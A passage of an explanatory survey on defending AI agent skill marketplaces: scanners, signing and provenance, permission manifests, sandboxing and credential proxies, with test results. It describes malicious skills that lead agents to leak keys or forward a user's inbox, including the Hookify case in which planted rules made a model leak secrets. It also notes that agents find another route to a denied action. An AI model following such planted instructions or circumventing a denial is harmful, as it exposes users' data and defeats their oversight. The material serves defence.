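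VirusTotal's measured false-alarm rate may also be too low, because the benign skills in MalSkillBench are ClawHub's most downloaded ones that had passed the marketplace's screening, which used VirusTotal. The other tools' results depend on the language model they use. These tests used small models, such as GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and larger current models may well do better.

### Using attention to find the suspicious passage

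Etteib and colleagues tried a different way to make scanning cheaper. Their detector, Locate-and-Judge, uses a very small language model to find the relevant passages and a larger one to judge them.

It relies on the attention weights inside the small model, which are numbers that describe how strongly each token of a text influences the model's processing of later ones. The researchers reasoned that a malicious instruction can only work if the agent's model pays attention to it. They split a skill into passages, such as headings, paragraphs and blocks of code, and have the small model read the file as if it were about to carry out the instructions. For each token *i*, they average the attention it receives over the model's last four layers to get *Aᵢ*. The score of a passage *s* is the sum over its tokens,

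score(*s*) = Σ *Aᵢ*.

The larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then estimates how likely each of the five highest-scoring passages is to be malicious. The detector flags the skill if any estimate exceeds a fixed threshold.

In a laboratory test with 21 malicious skills, the harmful passage ranked in the top five in 86% of cases and in the top ten in 95%. A keyword search did as well for the top five but couldn't improve beyond that, because it never selects a passage without a keyword. The whole detector caught only 11 of the 21 skills and raised no false alarms. In most of the misses, the small model had found the right passage and the larger one had cleared it.

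Scanning 134,934 real skills cost about $34, compared with about $76 for having DeepSeek read every skill in full. The saving is useful but far smaller than the "order-of-magnitude" reduction the researchers claim in their summary.

Two reviewers then checked 359 skills that this detector or the full reading had flagged. They confirmed 131 as malicious, classed 80 as offensive or dual-use security tools and 27 as false alarms, and could not settle the other 121. The reported precision of 83% counts only the 131 malicious skills and the 27 false alarms. The confirmed malicious skills are 36% of all 359 reviewed, and the true precision depends on what the 121 unsettled cases are.

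Locate-and-Judge caught 109 of the 131 malicious skills, and the full reading caught 81. The difference was largest for skills that posed as harmless tools, where Locate-and-Judge caught 68 of 82 and the full reading caught 37. Etteib and colleagues think that pages of innocent documentation distract a model that reads everything. The full reading did better on short installer commands, which Locate-and-Judge often failed to separate from the surrounding text. Neither method's true recall is known, because nobody knows how many malicious skills both missed.

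The researchers also compared their detector, Locate-and-Judge, with SkillSpector and Cisco's scanner on 65 malicious and 13 benign skills. Locate-and-Judge caught 62 of the malicious skills, SkillSpector caught 13 and Cisco's scanner caught 10. But the sample came from skills that the researchers' own methods had flagged, which favours Locate-and-Judge. Locate-and-Judge also wrongly flagged seven of the benign skills, while SkillSpector flagged one and Cisco's scanner none.

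### SkillSpector and scanning in practice

SkillSpector is free, open source and part of ClawHub's checks, so many users depend on its results. It combines three of the four methods. Its static stage uses regular expressions, YARA rules, code analysis and taint tracking to look for 64 patterns, and checks a skill's packages against a database of known flaws. An optional stage uses a language model to assess context and filter out false alarms. According to NVIDIA's documentation, SkillSpector doesn't run skills, can't read text in images or compiled code, and may miss patterns in languages other than English.

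Each finding adds to a risk score. A critical finding adds 50 points, a high one 25, a medium one 10 and a low one 5, and the total rises by 30% if the skill includes executable scripts. The advice is not to install a skill that scores above 50. Two high findings in a skill with a script give 65 points, so a tool that reads an API key and sends it to the proper service could exceed that threshold.

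NVIDIA puts SkillSpector's precision at about 87% with the language model switched on. Ou and colleagues measured 69.8% on MalSkillBench, where about half the skills are malicious. In a test using the 157 malicious skills from Liu and colleagues' study, SkillSpector flagged 20.9% of the malicious skills and 20.7% of the benign ones, which is no better than chance. Ou and colleagues had to run it with GPT-4.1-nano, a much weaker model than NVIDIA's defaults, so these results probably understate what it can do.

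Two small trials by the company Workloft, both with the language model off, show what the false alarms look like. Churchill (2026), in *A skill scanner flagged 15 of our 53 skills to delete*, found that nearly all 15 were official plugins from the companies that make the agents. One was the skill for creating new skills. In November, Alfred and Bob (2026), in *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours*, ran SkillSpector on 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files. They read all 276 high or critical findings it reported and found nothing malicious. Seven findings pointed to real but harmless or outdated choices, and the other 269 were wrong. Several came from security tools that contained an attack phrase in order to block it.

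The scanner still stopped nine of the ten malicious skills they planted. They now run it before every installation and again each night, when it raises an alert only for findings that nobody has reviewed. NVIDIA's *A Trust Pipeline for Agent Skills* similarly recommends that publishers fix each high-risk finding or record why they accept it. Recording the reason saves the next reviewer from repeating the work.

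Human reviewers can also miss instructions that reach the agent. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (October 2026), which follows the company's analysis of 35,878 submitted skills, covers this problem. Liu and colleagues had already found such instructions in comments and invisible characters, so reviewers should read the raw file, not just the formatted page.

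The right response to an alarm depends on who receives it. A marketplace that automatically removed every flagged skill would remove many good ones, so it needs a second check. A user choosing between several weather skills loses little by skipping the flagged one. Some skills are also more likely to be malicious than others. An alarm about a widely used plugin from a known company is probably false, but the same alarm should be taken seriously if the skill comes from a new account and requires an outside download.

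## Signing skills and recording where they came from

A clean scan only helps a user who has the same files the scanner examined. A signature lets the user check that the files match and see who vouched for them, but the Agent Skills format has no field for one. Pico points out in *Agent Skills Has No Integrity Layer. We Built One* that a publisher can enter any name as the author, including "anthropic". Pico writes for AgentLair, which is developing a signing scheme for skills.

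### Building and checking a signature

A weather skill might contain SKILL.md, a script that requests the forecast, and a reference document that explains the weather codes. The publisher's signing tool hashes each file and lists the file names and hashes in a manifest. It then signs the manifest with the publisher's private key and adds the signature to the skill's folder.

Suppose an attacker alters the script on a download server so that it also reads the user's .env file. After the download, the user's verifier checks the manifest's signature with the publisher's public key, then recomputes the three hashes and compares them with the list. The hashes in this table are invented and shortened. A real hash made with SHA-256, a common method, has 64 characters.

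| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash after download | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SKILL.md | 3f9a | 3f9a | Match |
| scripts/forecast.py | 71c2 | b846 | Altered |
| references/codes.md | e05d | e05d | Match |

The verifier needs to check both the signature and the hashes. If the attacker changes 71c2 to b846 in the manifest, the signature no longer matches, and the attacker can't make a new one without the private key. If the attacker changes a file but leaves the manifest alone, the signature is still valid, and only the hash comparison reveals the change. When Pico added one byte to a file in a signed skill, the signature check passed and the hash comparison failed. The agents with the Plugin4Shell flaw had skipped this kind of comparison.

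Signing only SKILL.md would not have exposed the attack, because that file never changed. If only the scripts were signed, an attacker could rewrite the instructions without invalidating the signature.

AgentLair's scheme combines the file hashes into one value for the whole folder. If the files *f*₁ to *fₙ* have the paths *p*₁ to *pₙ*, in alphabetical order, and H is the hash function, the value is

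*d* = H(*p*₁ ‖ 0 ‖ H(*f*₁) ‖ newline ‖ … ‖ *pₙ* ‖ 0 ‖ H(*fₙ*) ‖ newline),

where ‖ means joining the pieces end to end and 0 is a separator. Sorting the files ensures that every computer gets the same result. Including the paths means that renaming a file, or swapping the contents of two files, also changes *d*.

A verifier should also reject files that the manifest doesn't list, because a script may load other code from its own folder, as the signed updater in the TrojanPony campaign did.

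### Whose key it is

Anyone can create a key, so an attacker can alter the weather skill and sign it with their own. The signature will be valid, and the user has to know who owns the key. There are three common ways to connect a key with a publisher.

A company can issue a root certificate, which contains a public key and is the starting point for checking everything the company signs. A user who trusts NVIDIA needs only one such certificate to check all its signed skills. But the certificate has to be genuine, and NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* directs users to download it from the same GitHub repository that holds the skills. Someone who took over that repository could replace both, and only users who already had the old certificate would notice. For signed catalogue data, OpenClaw's *Marketplace feeds* requires public keys to come through a trusted release or from the operator,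 not from the server that hosts the data.

Users can instead keep their own list of trusted keys, as they do with skillsign, a tool built for agents. This suits small publishers because they don't need anyone to issue them a certificate. However, the user has to get each publisher's key through a channel that an attacker doesn't control, and the publisher has to protect the private key for years. Infostealers already collect SSH keys, and a signing key in an ordinary file is just as exposed.

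Sigstore, an open-source project, avoids long-lived keys. Red Hat's *Who really built that?* (2026) explains the process for agent cards, documents in which agents describe themselves to other agents, but the steps are the same for a skill:

1. The publisher, or the automated workflow that prepares the release, logs in with an existing account.
2. Sigstore's certificate authority checks the login and issues a certificate that ties a new key to that account. The certificate is valid for only a few minutes.
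3. The publisher signs the files with the new key.
4. Sigstore enters the signature and certificate in a public log that nobody can quietly edit.
5. The publisher's software discards the private key.

The log entry shows that the publisher signed while the certificate was valid, so users can still check the signature years later. Publishers can also search the log for signatures they didn't make.

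An attacker can also sign a skill with Sigstore, using an ordinary email account, so the user has to specify which account should have signed it. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) notes that the log records who signed a file but not which marketplace distributed it. This matters little to a user who checks for the expected signer, because the marketplace doesn't affect whether the copy is genuine. It matters more to a company that wants its employees to install only from its own catalogue.

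### Recording how a skill was built

A publisher's signature shows who vouched for the files, but not how they were made. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework for recording that. Under SLSA, a build service signs a statement about each file it makes. The statement identifies the file by its hash and, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), records which service built it, the build instructions and settings, and the hashes of the packages that went into it. A user can then check that the file came from the expected source code and a build service they trust.

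SLSA also grades the strength of this evidence. The original version had four levels, from a basic record of the build to an isolated build with two people reviewing every change. Since version 1.0, published in 2023, builds have had three levels, none of which requires two-person review.

Most skills are plain text with nothing to build, so a SLSA record would show little more than which repository and commit the files came from. The record is more useful for plugins, because ClawHub asks publishers of code plugins to ship JavaScript they have already built, according to OpenClaw's *ClawHub*. A reviewer may therefore read the source code while users run a different file, and a SLSA record can connect the two. It would expose a publisher who added malicious code on their own computer after the source was reviewed. A plugin with malicious code in its source would still be harmful, even with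 an accurate record.

According to *Agentic process evidence* (2026), the standard lists of a program's components show which programs contain a vulnerable package, but not which model wrote a change or whether a person reviewed it. Those details matter for skills that agents write. The agents have proposed isnad chains to record authors and reviewers.

A record of origin is weaker if nobody signs it. GitHub's (2026) command-line tool gh skill, launched in April, writes the source repository, version and folder hash into the frontmatter of each installed skill's SKILL.md. This lets a user trace a copied skill and look for updates, but anyone who alters the skill can also alter the record. The edit also changes the file's hash, so a signature made over the original folder should fail on the installed copy.

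According to OpenClaw's *Skills CLI*, the program links to a skill's exact source commit only when ClawHub's server has determined the source itself, not when the publisher has just declared a source address.

### Signing at NVIDIA and in haiku.skills

NVIDIA announced its verified skills in May 2026. It signs them in the OpenSSF Model Signing format, which the Open Source Security Foundation created for machine-learning models. The format suits skills because one signature can cover a whole folder. NVIDIA puts the signature in a separate file, skill.oms.sig. To check a skill, the user downloads NVIDIA's root certificate, installs a verifier and runs it on the installed folder.

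By default, the check fails if someone has added a file since NVIDIA signed the folder, and NVIDIA's documentation recommends this setting for production. But both sample commands in NVIDIA's announcement make the verifier ignore unsigned files. A user who copies them would detect the altered forecast script in the earlier example, but not an extra file beside it. NVIDIA describes its signing of skills as a public experiment.

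haiku.skills, a Python library for loading skills, uses Sigstore instead. Publishers sign in through a web browser, and the library saves the signature in the skill's folder. Users list the accounts they trust, each with the login service that vouches for it. haiku.skills' *Signing and verification* sets out what happens next:

| Situation | Result |
|---|---|
| The user has listed no trusted accounts | The skill loads, marked as unverified |
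| The user has listed accounts, but the skill has no signature | The skill loads, marked as unverified |
| The signature is valid and from a listed account | The skill loads, marked as verified |
| The signature fails the check | The library rejects the skill |

The second row is a serious weakness because an attacker who alters a signed skill can delete the signature, and the skill will load like any other unsigned one. To prevent this, an application that uses the library has to refuse skills marked as unverified. Red Hat's system for agent cards has the same gap, since it accepts unsigned cards even when enforcement is on. Red Hat allows this so that teams can adopt signing gradually. That makes sense during a changeover, but once a publisher signs every skill, a missing signature should count as a failure.

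The hash in haiku.skills also leaves out some files, including hidden files, compiled Python files and the node_modules folder, where JavaScript projects keep the packages they install. These files can contain code that a skill runs, so someone could change that code without invalidating the signature.

The library's documentation includes a sample GitHub workflow that signs skills whenever someone changes the instructions or scripts on the main branch. Anyone who can change that branch can therefore get a valid signature without stealing a key. The workflow doesn't run when someone edits only a reference document, but the hash covers that document, so the old signature stops matching and signature checks will reject a legitimate update.

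### What marketplaces and agents check by default

In February 2026, *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, recommended that every marketplace skill carry its author's signature. None of the systems in this table requires a valid signature from the publisher by default.

| System | What it checks by default |
|---|---|
| Claude Code plugins | That the files match the pinned commit, if the marketplace has set one |
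| GitHub's gh skill | Whether the source has changed, when the user asks for updates |
| OpenClaw skills from ClawHub | ClawHub's verdict on the release |
| OpenClaw plugins from ClawHub | That the downloaded package matches ClawHub's hash |
| NVIDIA's verified skills | Nothing, unless the user runs a separate verifier |
| haiku.skills | Nothing about the signer, unless the user has listed trusted accounts |

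Anthropic's documentation says Claude Code marketplace owners can choose to pin a plugin to an exact commit, so Red Hat was wrong when it wrote in August that the marketplace system had no version pinning. Red Hat also wrote that the system had no code signing, and the documentation doesn't describe any signature check. The validation command looks for problems such as missing fields and badly formed names. Claude Code also blocks outside marketplaces that use one of Anthropic's reserved names, such as claude-plugins-official, which prevents exact imitations of the name but doesn't authenticate the plugins.

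ClawHub's "verify" command, added to its command-line program on 25 May (ClawHub, 2026), retrieves the ClawHub server's stored decision about a skill. The user is therefore relying on the marketplace rather than on proof from the publisher, although the command is easy to mistake for a signature check. If ClawHub adds an information card to an installed skill's folder, the folder's hash changes, but OpenClaw doesn't reject the skill for that reason alone.

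For plugins, OpenClaw compares the downloaded package with a hash from ClawHub. This check would reveal a damaged download, but an attacker who controlled ClawHub could replace both the package and the hash. Older versions of OpenClaw did not enforce the check. OSV's *OpenClaw B-M3* (2026), a vulnerability record from April, lists versions up to 2026.4.1 as affected and 2026.4.8 as fixed.

OpenClaw has also built support for signed catalogue data from ClawHub. It can't use this yet for ClawHub's own catalogue, because ClawHub hasn't generated the key and handed it over. Even then, the signature would come from the marketplace, not from each skill's publisher. OpenClaw is stricter about its own software, and its release process refuses any version without a valid signature, including old versions the team wants to republish.

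### A loading procedure that limits each signer

In *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, Metere (2026) argues that an agent should treat even a signed skill as untrusted code until someone has verified its behaviour. Metere works for Enclawed, which makes a security-hardened agent framework, and bases the proposal on that framework.

In this scheme, the manifest includes a sensitivity label, the actions the skill needs to take, its signer, a version number and a verification level. The operator (the person or company that runs the agent) keeps a list of trusted signers. Before the agent reads any outside material, its host program takes seven steps:

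1. Read the manifest, and reject it if fields are missing or unknown.
2. Find the signer in the trusted list.
3. Check the signature over the manifest and the skill's contents.
4. Check that the signer may approve skills with this sensitivity label.
5. Check that the operator may use skills with this label.
6. Check that the signer may grant the stated verification level.
7. Register the declared actions with the part of the program that enforces limits.

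If any step fails, the program blocks the skill from loading and records the reason. Once the skill is loaded, the agent cannot change it during the session without approval, and any approved change creates a new skill that needs verification before the next session.

At the lowest of the four verification levels, "unverified", a person has to approve every action that can't be undone, such as sending an email. An authorised signer has examined a "declared" skill and vouches that it stays within its declared actions, so the agent can take those actions without asking. A "tested" skill has also passed a trial with hostile agents. A "formal" skill has a proof that a computer can check, though Metere calls this level aspirational. The aim is to reduce approval requests, because people who receive too many start approving them without reading.

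Steps 4 and 6 limit what a trusted signer can approve. For example, a company could allow its weather team to sign only public skills and to grant at most the "declared" level. Step 4 would then reject a confidential skill signed by the team, and step 6 would reject a public skill that the team had marked as "tested".

But none of the steps limits which actions each signer may approve. The weather team could sign a public skill that makes payments, and it would load as long as the manifest declared the payments. The trusted list also doesn't include the highest verification level each signer may grant, which step 6 requires, so anyone implementing the scheme would have to add it.

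After a publisher fixes a flaw in a skill, the old version still has a valid signature, so an attacker can offer it as the current one. Metere's procedure uses the version number to reject the old version if the program has already seen a newer one. This does not protect a new user who has never seen the newer version.

To pass the check for the "tested" level, a skill's changes to a set of test files must match the irreversible actions that the log records as approved and successfully carried out. Both must contain the same operations on the same targets, the same number of times. Metere ran this check in 27,000 simulated sessions, and it caught every fault without a false alarm. The faults were all of the four kinds that the check catches by definition, so the result confirms that the code works but not that it would stop a wider range of attacks.

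The check also can't detect a skill that reads data and sends it out through a channel the log doesn't cover, because no test file changes. A "tested" label is therefore weak evidence that a skill doesn't steal credentials.

For the "formal" level, *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) proposes that publishers supply three files of evidence about what a skill can do, the first of which summarises each script's effects. An authorised signer then signs a statement tying those files to the manifest. The host program could recheck the evidence without trusting whoever produced it.

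### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature shows that someone with access to a particular key or account signed the skill and that the files it covers haven't changed since, but not that the signer is honest. The publishers of the credential-stealing weather skill and the ClawHavoc skills could have signed them, so signing would probably have prevented few of the thefts researchers have documented on ClawHub.

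Signatures are more useful when an attacker impersonates or replaces a known publisher. A user who had listed Paperclip's real account as a trusted signer could have rejected the clones, because the attacker couldn't sign as Paperclip. Someone who takes over an abandoned repository doesn't get the previous owner's private key either.

Automated Sigstore signing offers less certain protection against such a takeover. In the haiku.skills example, the trusted identity is a GitHub workflow's web address, which includes the account name. Someone who took over that name and recreated the repository and workflow could probably obtain the same identity. A verifier can avoid this by also checking the permanent ID number that GitHub assigns to each account.

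An honest publisher can also sign a skill or plugin that is unsafe. Red Hat describes Hookify, a plugin in Anthropic's official marketplace that reads rules from the user's project folder and passes them to the model as trusted instructions. Researchers at Pluto Security planted malicious rules in a project and tested five versions with Claude Opus 4.6, and the model leaked secrets from the user's machine every time. Anthropic closed the report, reasoning that a user who trusts a folder also trusts the instructions in it. A signature on Hookify would have stayed valid because the harmful text was outside the plugin. A signature would also have stayed valid in AIR's demonstration, in which a linked web page changed after review.

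### Stolen keys and revocation

A thief with a publisher's private key can sign malicious skills so that they look genuine. If the key was in use for years, users may not be able to tell which signatures the thief made, so Red Hat warns that everything signed with it becomes suspect. A public log records when each signature was made, so if the publisher knows when the key was stolen, users can keep trusting earlier signatures.

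Revocation is an announcement that users should stop trusting a key or a signature. In AgentLair's design, each signed record includes a web address where a verifier can check for revocations. Pico notes that a thief can keep signing with a stolen key until the publisher discovers the theft and revokes the key. The thief could presumably also put a different address in new records, so a verifier should get the address from a source it already trusts. AgentLair hadn't yet built its revocation service when Pico described the design.

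NVIDIA's instructions list three things a user needs to check a skill: the skill itself, its signature and the root certificate. None of these is a list of revoked signatures, so a copy of a skill that NVIDIA had withdrawn would probably still pass.

To sign a skill as its publisher with Sigstore, a thief needs the publisher's account or control of the signing workflow. The certificates expire within minutes, so revoking one achieves little. Instead, the publisher has to regain control of the account, and users have to reject the versions the thief signed. Red Hat recommends that publishers require a second person to review every change, and start a release only from a version tag that nobody can move to other code. This is safer than the haiku.skills example, which signs every relevant change to the main branch.

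Revocation doesn't help with a skill already installed unless the agent checks again. Metere's procedure checks signatures when the agent starts, then locks the list of trusted signers. An operator who learns of a stolen key during a session would have to restart the agent to remove the key's owner from the list. Metere proposes that the agent drop the affected skills the next time one of them tries to act, but lists this as an unsolved problem.

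## Limiting what an installed skill can reach

Scanners miss some malicious skills, and a dishonest publisher or someone with a stolen signing key can produce a valid signature. Limiting a skill's access reduces the damage in both cases, because the limits work even if nobody has recognised the skill as malicious. The usual starting point is a permission manifest, which lists the files, network addresses and secrets the skill needs.

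A manifest is only text, so a thief can declare that a weather skill needs no files and still include a script that reads the user's .env file. The operating system will open the file because the script runs with the user's access. Thor (2026) argues in *skill.md Is an Unsigned Binary With Your Keys* that declaring permissions is useless unless something enforces them. Android enforces them for phone apps by refusing requests that go beyond an app's permissions. Li and colleagues add that an unenforced restriction can be worse than none because it gives the user false confidence.

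### A manifest for a weather skill

A minimal manifest for a weather skill could have four rules. The skill may connect only to Open-Meteo's forecast server. It may not open files outside its own folder, receive any secrets or start other programs. Open-Meteo doesn't need an API key, so a script that requests a forecast would still work. The table shows which steps of a key theft, or of an attack with a false prerequisite, each rule would block.

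| Step in the attack | Rule that blocks it |
|---|---|
| The script opens the .env file | No files outside the skill's folder |
| The script looks for the same keys in environment variables | No secrets |
| The script posts the keys to the thief's server | One network address |
| The agent downloads a "required" installer | One network address |
| The agent runs the installer | No other programs |

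The credential-stealing weather skill had to read the key file and then post its contents, so either the file rule or the network rule would have stopped the upload. The file rule is safer because the copy on skills.sh also printed the keys, which could have put them in the model's context even with the network blocked.

None of the rules covers a command that the user pastes into a terminal, as Koi described in the ClawHavoc campaign, because the agent doesn't run it.

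A strict manifest can also break a good skill. Steinberger's weather skill has no script and relies on the curl program, so the agent would need either permission to run curl for the one address the skill uses or a separate tool for fetching web pages.

A malicious skill can also openly declare all the access it needs to steal credentials, so someone has to check whether the request fits the skill's purpose. Thor suggests automating part of this check, for example by rejecting any weather skill that requests access to the .env file.

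### Checking files, network traffic and commands

An agent reads files, sends requests and runs commands by calling tools, so its software can check each call before it runs. The system built for *SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) translates each call into a permission, such as reading a file or posting data to the web. It compares that permission with the manifest, then allows the call, blocks it or asks the user.

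Commands are harder to check because a single command can start a script that reads many files and contacts a server. SkillGuard has a second agent read the command and any script it refers to, and list the permissions they need. The list is only a prediction and can miss what a script does with code it downloads later.

Operating system isolation confines a running program and everything it starts. It refuses access when the program tries to open a forbidden file, so it doesn't depend on predicting what the program will do. According to Thor, Claude Code's command sandbox uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux for isolation, and sends network traffic through a proxy that can filter it.

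File limits work best when a skill needs few files. Li and colleagues describe a December 2025 demonstration in which a supposed GIF converter downloaded and ran MedusaLocker, a program that encrypts a victim's files for ransom. A sandbox that let the converter write only to an output folder would have protected the files outside that folder.

They would not have stopped another demonstration, in which the security company Mitiga published a supposed testing tool that sent out a developer's entire codebase. A testing tool legitimately needs to read the code. A network limit could have stopped the transfer, but only if it blocked the destination. A skill allowed to contact GitHub, for example, could upload the code to the thief's account there.

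Pan and colleagues tested SkillGuard on 50 skills, each with two malicious versions. One version blended the harmful instruction into the skill's normal steps, and the other inserted it bluntly. The table shows how many attacks succeeded without and with SkillGuard, and how many legitimate tasks the agents completed when running the blended versions.

| Agent and model | Blended attacks | Obvious attacks | Legitimate tasks completed |
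|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39 → 27 of 50 | 28 → 18 of 50 | 39 → 39 of 42 |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.4-mini | 12 → 3 of 50 | 24 → 7 of 50 | 40 → 32 of 41 |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 → 1 of 50 | 3 → 2 of 50 | 29 → 29 of 41 |
| All three | 35.3% → 20.7% | 36.7% → 18.0% | 87.1% → 80.6% |

SkillGuard roughly halved the number of successful attacks. It also reduced the number of legitimate tasks completed. Most of that drop was on Codex, which completed eight fewer, probably because some manifests left out permissions it needed. The test automatically approved every permission in the manifest, so a careful user might have stopped more attacks.

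However, the researchers wrote each manifest from the clean version of the skill, so the results apply to an attacker who alters a good skill but can't change its manifest, not to one who publishes a new skill and writes its manifest too.

### How people respond to approval prompts

Some actions are reasonable in one task and dangerous in another, so many agents ask the user to approve them. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that 64% often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. The share was 21% for reading secrets or other sensitive files and 36% for using the internet, external APIs or connected tools, and stealing a key usually requires both kinds of action.

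Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely than others to say they often approved actions without close review (70% compared with 43%). The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The answers are self-reported, and the sample doesn't represent all developers.

Frequent prompts are one reason for this. In a study of 16 people, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) found that 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts and only three read them carefully. Prompts are also hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the action was approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script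 looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

A permission prompt can offer more specific options than "allow" or "deny". The system in *Options, Not Clicks* let participants permit email only to addresses at one company, for example. Participants granted limited permissions 3.5 times as often with this system as with ordinary prompts.

A model can also decide when to ask the user for permission, as in Claude Code's Auto Mode. But *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which automated permission systems missed some actions that went beyond the user's request.

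Denying one request may not be enough either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes that agents look for another way to finish a task after a refusal. If the user stops an agent from opening a file with its file tool, the agent may try a command instead, so a limit has to cover every way the agent could open the file.

### Keeping credentials away from skills

A skill can't steal a key that isn't there. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) reports that many agent frameworks tell developers to store keys as unencrypted environment variables, which programs started by the agent can usually read. A credential proxy, a separate program that holds the keys and makes authenticated requests for the agent, avoids this. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes one designed for healthcare:

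1. The agent runs in a container that holds no keys, and sends its request to the proxy in a neighbouring container.
2. The proxy checks the destination, the size of the request and how many requests the agent has made.
3. The proxy adds the key and forwards the request to the outside service.
4. The service replies to the proxy, which passes the response to the agent.

A malicious skill that searches the agent's container finds no key to send. But if the proxy and the agent run under the same user account on a laptop, without isolation, a skill may be able to read the proxy's files.

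*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) extends the idea to SSH. A local program carries out approved actions on remote machines, so the agent never holds the SSH key. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) reports a small test of a similar product, Corvic Security Vault. In the test, which the researchers ran in their own account, the agent's code named a service and completed an authenticated request to it without receiving a reusable key.

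A proxy wouldn't necessarily stop a skill like letssendit, which didn't need to copy a key. While a malicious skill is running, it can make any request the proxy permits.

Narrow tokens limit this kind of misuse. If the user gives the agent a token that can only read a calendar, a malicious skill can read the calendar but can't delete appointments or open the user's email. A token that expires after ten minutes is useless to a thief who finds it the next day, but a short lifetime doesn't help if the thief acts at once or if the skill can keep asking for new tokens.

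*Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes storing an agent's keys in hardware that won't release them, with a separate key for each service. The agent could still ask the hardware to use a key, so a person would also sign a statement of what the agent may do and approve individual actions.

### SkillFortify: declared and inferred permissions

Before installing a skill, a user can also check whether the permissions it declares match those its files appear to need. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes SkillFortify, an open-source tool that makes this comparison.

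SkillFortify covers eight kinds of resource, including files, the network, environment variables and shell commands. Each has four levels of access, in the order none, read, write and admin. The tool infers the level from features of the text and code. A web address implies at least read access to the network, for instance, and an instruction to post data implies write access. If *D*(*r*) is the declared level for resource *r* and *I*(*r*) is the inferred level, the violations are

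*V* = {*r* : *I*(*r*) > *D*(*r*)}.

Suppose the weather skill declares only read access to the network. A script that reads the .env file and posts its contents needs read access to files and write access to the network, so *V* contains both resources. SkillFortify can make this comparison only if the skill declares its permissions, which the Agent Skills format doesn't require.

Bhardwaj proves that if *V* is empty, the skill can't exceed its declared permissions when it runs. The proof assumes that the inferred levels cover everything the skill does, but SkillFortify infers them only from the operations it can extract from the files. The proof therefore doesn't cover commands that a script assembles while running, or anything a model decides to do after reading the instructions. The levels also don't distinguish between network addresses, so a skill with write access could post data to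 any server. SkillFortify doesn't enforce anything while a skill runs, although Bhardwaj includes a design for a sandbox that would.

In a test on 270 malicious and 270 benign skills, SkillFortify flagged 250 of the malicious ones and none of the benign ones. Its precision *P* (the share of alarms that were right) was therefore 100%, and its recall *R* was 92.59%. The F1 score, which combines the two, was

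F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*) = 96.15%.

A program generated all 540 skills. Each malicious skill contains one of 13 types of attack, and the benign ones contain no malicious patterns. Bhardwaj acknowledges that real benign skills would be a harder test, because they often run programs and contact servers. SkillFortify caught 29 of the 30 skills that stole credentials from environment variables. It missed all eight cases of dependency confusion and four of the eight imitation names, which a tool can't reliably recognise without a list of legitimate ones.

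Pattern matching alone flagged all 250 skills, so the formal analysis caught nothing extra, and the F1 score doesn't measure its value. The formal analysis adds a guarantee about declared permissions, within the limits of what the tool can extract.

### Certificates tied to a set of skills

An agent whose skills have all passed their checks may later acquire one that nobody has approved. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) proposes a certificate that stops working when this happens.

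The certificate contains a hash computed from a list of the agent's skills and tools, with each one's version, permissions and code hash. When the agent requests a credential, a verifier computes the hash again from the current list and grants access only if

*H*(current skills) = *H*(certified skills).

Suppose a company certifies an agent with a weather skill and a calendar skill. If the agent installs a third skill, or an update changes the weather script, the two hashes differ and the verifier refuses the credential. A person or organisation then has to authorise the new set. The agent's conversations and memory aren't part of the hash, so ordinary use doesn't invalidate the certificate.

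The scheme protects only credentials that the agent has to request through the verifier, so a new skill could still read a key from an unprotected .env file. The verifier also needs a reliable list of what is installed, since a compromised agent could report the old list. For closed-source tools, the hash covers only the public description, such as the name, version and available operations, so a vendor could change the tool's behaviour without changing the hash. The scheme also can't detect a malicious skill that was already in the certified set, because the hashes will match.

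### Misusing permissions a skill needs

Permission limits are weakest against attacks that need only the access a skill legitimately uses. In one attack that got past SkillGuard in testing, a mail skill's altered instructions directed the agent to forward every message in the inbox to another address "for monitoring". Forwarding requires the same permissions as sending ordinary mail, which the manifest already included. In another, the agent replaced politically sensitive words in a document, which takes the same file access as any other edit.

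Pan and colleagues recommend listing the network addresses that each skill may contact. This would stop a mail skill from sending messages to an unrelated server, but not from forwarding the inbox through the user's own mail service. Preventing that would require a limit on recipients or on the number of messages. A limit on recipients would also catch a skill, described by Liu and colleagues, that blind-copied the attacker on every email.

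Permissions can also depend on the task, an approach that *SkillScope* (2026) develops. If the user asks for a summary of the inbox, the mail skill needs to read messages but not send any.

A skill's instructions can also lead the agent to misuse tools that belong to other skills. Suppose a weather skill's text tells the agent to email the user's calendar to a stranger. The weather skill has no permission to send mail, but the agent does if the user has also loaded a mail skill. SkillGuard checks each action against the permissions of the whole session, which include those of every loaded skill, so it would probably allow the email. Loading only the skills that a task needs reduces this risk.

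Agents read standing instructions from files such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md at startup, so a skill that can write to these files can influence later sessions, even after the user removes the skill. Li and colleagues recommend making configuration files read-only during normal use and asking the user to confirm any change.

### What current agents enforce by default

The Agent Skills format has no standard permission manifest for agents to enforce. Skills run in isolation on Anthropic's Claude API, but users of OpenClaw and Claude Code have to turn on isolation themselves.

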